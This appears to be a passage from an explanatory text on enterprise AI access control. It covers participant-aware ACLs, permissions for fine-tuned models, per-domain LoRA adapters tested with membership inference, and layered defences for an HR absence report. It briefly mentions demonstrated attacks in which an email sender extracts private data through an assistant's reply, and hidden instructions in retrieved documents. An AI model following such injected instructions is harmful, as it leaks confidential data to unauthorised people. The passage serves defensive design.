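These checks protect data from the person asking, but an assistant also writes emails and shared documents for other people. When Alice's assistant drafts a reply to Bob, a search under Alice's permissions can bring in files that Bob may not read. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, argue that the application should check the permissions of everyone involved. If P is the set of participants, document d may enter the model's input only when

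P ⊆ ACL(d).

Suppose Bob asks how a product launch is going, and the search finds three relevant documents.

| Document | ACL | Alice asks for herself | Reply to Bob | Reply to Bob, copied to Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch schedule | Alice, Bob, Charlie | Used | Used | Used |
| Design notes | Alice, Bob | Used | Used | Left out |
| Draft budget | Alice, Charlie | Used | Left out | Left out |

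A filter that checks the draft against Alice's role would allow content from all three documents, because Alice may read them all. The participant rule leaves out the budget without having to check Bob's email for malicious instructions. This matters because Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate attacks in which a sender obtains private data through a reply that looks harmless to Alice.

As an exception to the rule, the application may ask for Alice's explicit consent to use the budget if she reviews drafts before they go out. If the assistant sends emails without review, it must leave the budget out. The consent request should name the document, because Alice can't always tell from a draft what went into it.

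Without consent, the rule can block ordinary work. If Bob asks for a meeting and only Alice can see her calendar, the assistant can't suggest a time. A separate view that shows Bob when Alice is busy, but not why, would solve this. If Bob works for another company, he may not be on any ACL, and the assistant would have little to use beyond his email and public information.

The participants in a shared document are everyone who can read it, including people who never use the assistant. If Alice later gives Dev access, Dev can read text that the assistant wrote before anyone checked Dev's permissions. The application would need to check permissions again whenever someone new gets access.

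### Who may use a fine-tuned model

When a model has been fine-tuned on company files, a search filter cannot stop it from drawing on individual documents. Bhatt and colleagues therefore control access to the model as a whole. A user may access it only if they are allowed to read every private document in its training data.

One forbidden document is enough to exclude a user, so a model trained on all of a company's private files might be available to nobody. Take a company with four employees and five documents:

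| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer contracts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay review | Yes | No | No | No |

If an administrator has already chosen the users, a program selects every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, it has to choose both the users and the documents. Bhatt and colleagues look for a biclique, here a group of users and a group of documents such that every user may read every document. Their method takes the users on each distinct access control list (ACL) as a candidate group, finds the documents that the whole group may read, and multiplies the number of users by the number of documents.

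| Users | Documents open to all of them | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 4 |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | 3 | 9 |
| Alice and Bob | 4 | 8 |
| Alice | 5 | 5 |

The highest score is 9, so the company would train the model on the handbook, product guide and price list, and give it to Alice, Bob and Charlie. Including Erin would leave only the handbook to train on, and adding the contracts would exclude Charlie. The administrator can also set minimum sizes. With a minimum of four documents, Alice and Bob would be the best choice.

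The method is a shortcut that can miss the best group. If one document is open to Alice, Bob and Charlie and another to Alice, Bob and Erin, each ACL scores 3. Alice and Bob can read both documents and would score 4 as a group, but the method misses them because no document's ACL lists exactly those two. Finding the highest-scoring group is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well in companies, where a few groups usually control access to many documents. The score also weights all documents equally, so a canteen menu counts as much as a price list. The researchers suggest extending the method to give important documents or users more weight.

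Microsoft offers an initial version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. The rule is secure only while the ACLs are correct and up to date. If the company restricts the product guide to Alice, Bob and Charlie must lose access to the whole model, including what it learned from the price list. With retrieval, they would lose access only to the product guide. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and incorrect ACLs for future work, and Microsoft's *FineACL* project is studying how attacks on models can exploit badly administered ACLs.

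Retrieval therefore suits data whose permissions change often. Bhatt and colleagues say fine-tuning embeds a company's knowledge in a model more effectively and can reduce how much text the model has to read for each question. A stable set of document templates would be a good candidate for fine-tuning.

### Separate adapters for separate data

Jayaraman and colleagues avoid having one model that only a few people can use. They train a LoRA adapter for each data domain, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Where a layer of the original model computes Wx, the adapted layer computes

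Wx + BAx,

and training changes only the small matrices A and B. The application switches on the adapters for the user's domains. The sales representative's question runs through the original model and the sales adapter, while the personnel adapter, which may have memorised the bonuses, stays off. Each adapter follows the same rule as Microsoft's fine-tuned models, because everyone who uses it may read all its training data.

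Many employees have access to several domains, and the researchers tried three ways to combine those domains. "Activate" switches on several adapters at once. "Merge" combines their weights into one adapter. "Union" trains a new adapter on the combined data for each combination of domains that users can access.

They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One measure is how much more accurate a model is with the right adapters on than with the wrong ones. The table shows this gap for Llama when a user has access to two domains, counting an answer as correct only if it matches the reference word for word.

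| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 points | 18 points | 59 points |
| WMDP (questions on weapons-related science) | 27 points | 21 points | 34 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 5 points | 31 points |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 3 points | 4 points | 24 points |

Union does best on all four because separately trained adapters interfere with each other when combined. It also requires the most training, since ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, although Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer.

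A small gap can occur without a leak of forbidden data, because the original model may already have known some answers or interference may have lowered accuracy with the right adapters. The researchers therefore ran membership inference tests, which estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When each user had access to one domain, the tests separated that domain's training texts from the others with scores of 0.93 to 1.00 on these four datasets. Scores were 0.77 to 1.00 on a fifth dataset of medical articles, which an algorithm had divided into ten similar groups.

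For comparison, Jayaraman and colleagues trained one adapter on all the data and put a short label such as "use domain 1" before each question. Scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, so the label had almost no effect. This was a weak version of prompt-based control because the labels differed by only a word or two, and the researchers acknowledge that other prompts might work better.

The security guarantee comes from the design, since an adapter that is off can't influence the answer. The tests check that the software switches the adapter off.

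However, splitting the data makes the model less useful. On SimpleQA, Llama with separate adapters gave word-for-word answers to 55% of the questions it had trained on but only 2% of new ones. A single adapter trained on all ten domains managed 17% of the new ones. Each separate adapter learned from only a fraction of a small dataset, and the researchers expect more data to help. The large SimpleQA gaps in the table must therefore reflect recall of training questions, which is the right thing to measure for confidentiality but shows little about how well the adapters help with new work.

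The method also doesn't support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains, and it becomes either inaccurate or resource-intensive beyond a handful of domains. *AC-LoRA* describes a related system that chooses adapters based on the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the question, then merges their responses. It does this without training a separate component to choose between adapters. In both systems, a company can only grant or deny access to an adapter's entire dataset. If one personnel officer may read pay reviews and another may not, they need different adapters.

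### Permissions that are too broad or too coarse

All these methods enforce the permissions a company has recorded, even when those permissions are too broad. For example, a salary file may have sat unnoticed for years in a folder that all staff can open. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it the first time an employee asks about pay. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 news item about customers discovering that Copilot could let them read personnel documents and a chief executive's emails. Broad permissions are the likely cause, since Copilot searches only what the user may open.

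Other permissions are too coarse, like the HR data analyst's access to a records system that also holds medical notes. Models can also infer sensitive facts by combining harmless documents, so *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that checking identity only before retrieval is no longer enough. The review describes systems that also remove individual names or facts from retrieved text before the model reads it.

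A company can repair its permissions. This should come first, because it restricts the salary file in every program, including the ordinary file browser. It can be slow, because someone has to find out who needs each folder, and removing access can interrupt people's work. The assistant's own search can help find mistakes if an administrator searches for "salary" and "redundancy" from an ordinary employee's account and sees which files come back.

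Repairing ACLs doesn't help when a user needs only part of a file, but an aggregated view does. The company can create a database view that counts absence days by month and region, and give the analyst permission for the view but not the records, so the model doesn't receive any names. A fixed view covers only the questions its designers expected, but a query tool could let the analyst group absences by any of several approved columns and withhold results for small groups. Neither approach works well for prose such as interview notes, and an analyst can still compare totals from different months, which may reveal information about individuals.

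*Beyond Zero*, by Valente and Zalewski, sets out Google's plans for access control. They consider ordinary access control lists too coarse. In their design, before anyone requests access, AI labels documents by sensitivity and converts personnel and project records into attributes, such as a person's team and assigned customers. Fixed rules can then use these attributes when a request arrives. These rules form a "floor" that always applies. Above it, a "reasoning engine" assesses behaviour and can ask for a justification, a touch of a security key or a document owner's approval.

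In one example, a salesperson's agent, SalesGenie, is authorized to read sales reports but tries to open a strategic planning document. An older system that checks only access to the application allows this. The new system identifies the document as highly confidential and finds that a rule requires a relevant work assignment, while the salesperson covers only financial services accounts in the Northeast. The salesperson must confirm the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document.

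Labelling documents in advance has a real advantage over judging each answer. A document keeps the same label however a user words a question, and an administrator can list the labels and correct them. But AI will mislabel some documents, and their authors could write text that misleads it. The damage depends on how the rules use the labels. If a document needs both an ACL entry and a suitable label, so that

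allowed = (u ∈ ACL(d)) and (label(d) ∈ L(u)),

where L(u) is the set of labels open to user u, a wrong label can cause a false denial or fail to add protection, but it can't give anyone more access than the ACL does. If a label can grant access, one mistake may open a document to the whole company. Valente and Zalewski describe access that can grow as well as shrink with a user's needs, so they go further than this safer version. They also report no error rates, and the checks on behaviour can make the same kinds of mistake as any other classifier.

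Finally, a company can add a persona filter, as Yu proposes. The filter helps more with coarse permissions than with the exposed salary file, which employees can open without the assistant. Lorenzo and colleagues present ARBITER as a supplement to role-based access control, and they think its performance must improve before companies could deploy it even in that role.

### The absence report in a layered design

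These measures can work together when an HR leader and an HR data analyst both ask the absence question from Yu's example. Suppose the company has removed the analyst's permission to read medical notes but kept the leader's because she handles individual cases.

The analyst and the leader both log in, and the application takes their roles from the staff directory. It sends each person's questions to a database tool that runs with that person's own rights. For the analyst, the tool opens a view with absence days by month and department. The leader's view also includes broad reasons for leave, by region and type of job. Both views omit groups of fewer than ten people. The application then searches for documents that might explain the figures, using each person's ACLs and the sensitivity labels.

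The model writes each report from a different input, and the results are much like the two reports in Yu's example. An output filter then looks for names and medical details that neither report needs. If the leader asks the assistant to email her report to the regional managers, the application checks their permissions too, and has to write a new version if they aren't allowed to see reasons for leave.

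| Layer | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and directory | A user who claims to be the HR leader | A stolen account, or a role that is out of date |
| Row, column and document permissions | The analyst's requests for medical notes, however worded | Permissions that are themselves too broad |
| Aggregated views | Names and small groups in the figures | Inference from several reports |
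| AI labels enforced by code | A doctor's letter in a shared folder, if its label is right | A letter that the AI mislabels |
| Persona filter | An unneeded name from a document the user may read | Names it misses, and useful details it removes |
| Check on recipients | An email that gives managers the leader's version | A leader who copies the text into her own email |

The filter will still make mistakes, but they matter less here. If it misses a name in the leader's report, she sees something she could have looked up in the records. Without the earlier layers, the same mistake could show a medical note to a sales representative. Hidden instructions in a retrieved document are also less dangerous, but they could still make the report wrong. None of these layers checks whether the report's explanation of the trend is true.

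More layers can also mean more false denials, and a reader may not notice that something is missing. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends recording each search with the user's identity, the sources and their versions, the decision to allow, deny or redact, and the reason for it. If the analyst asks why one department is missing, an administrator can then find out whether the group was too small, the permission was wrong or the filter removed it.
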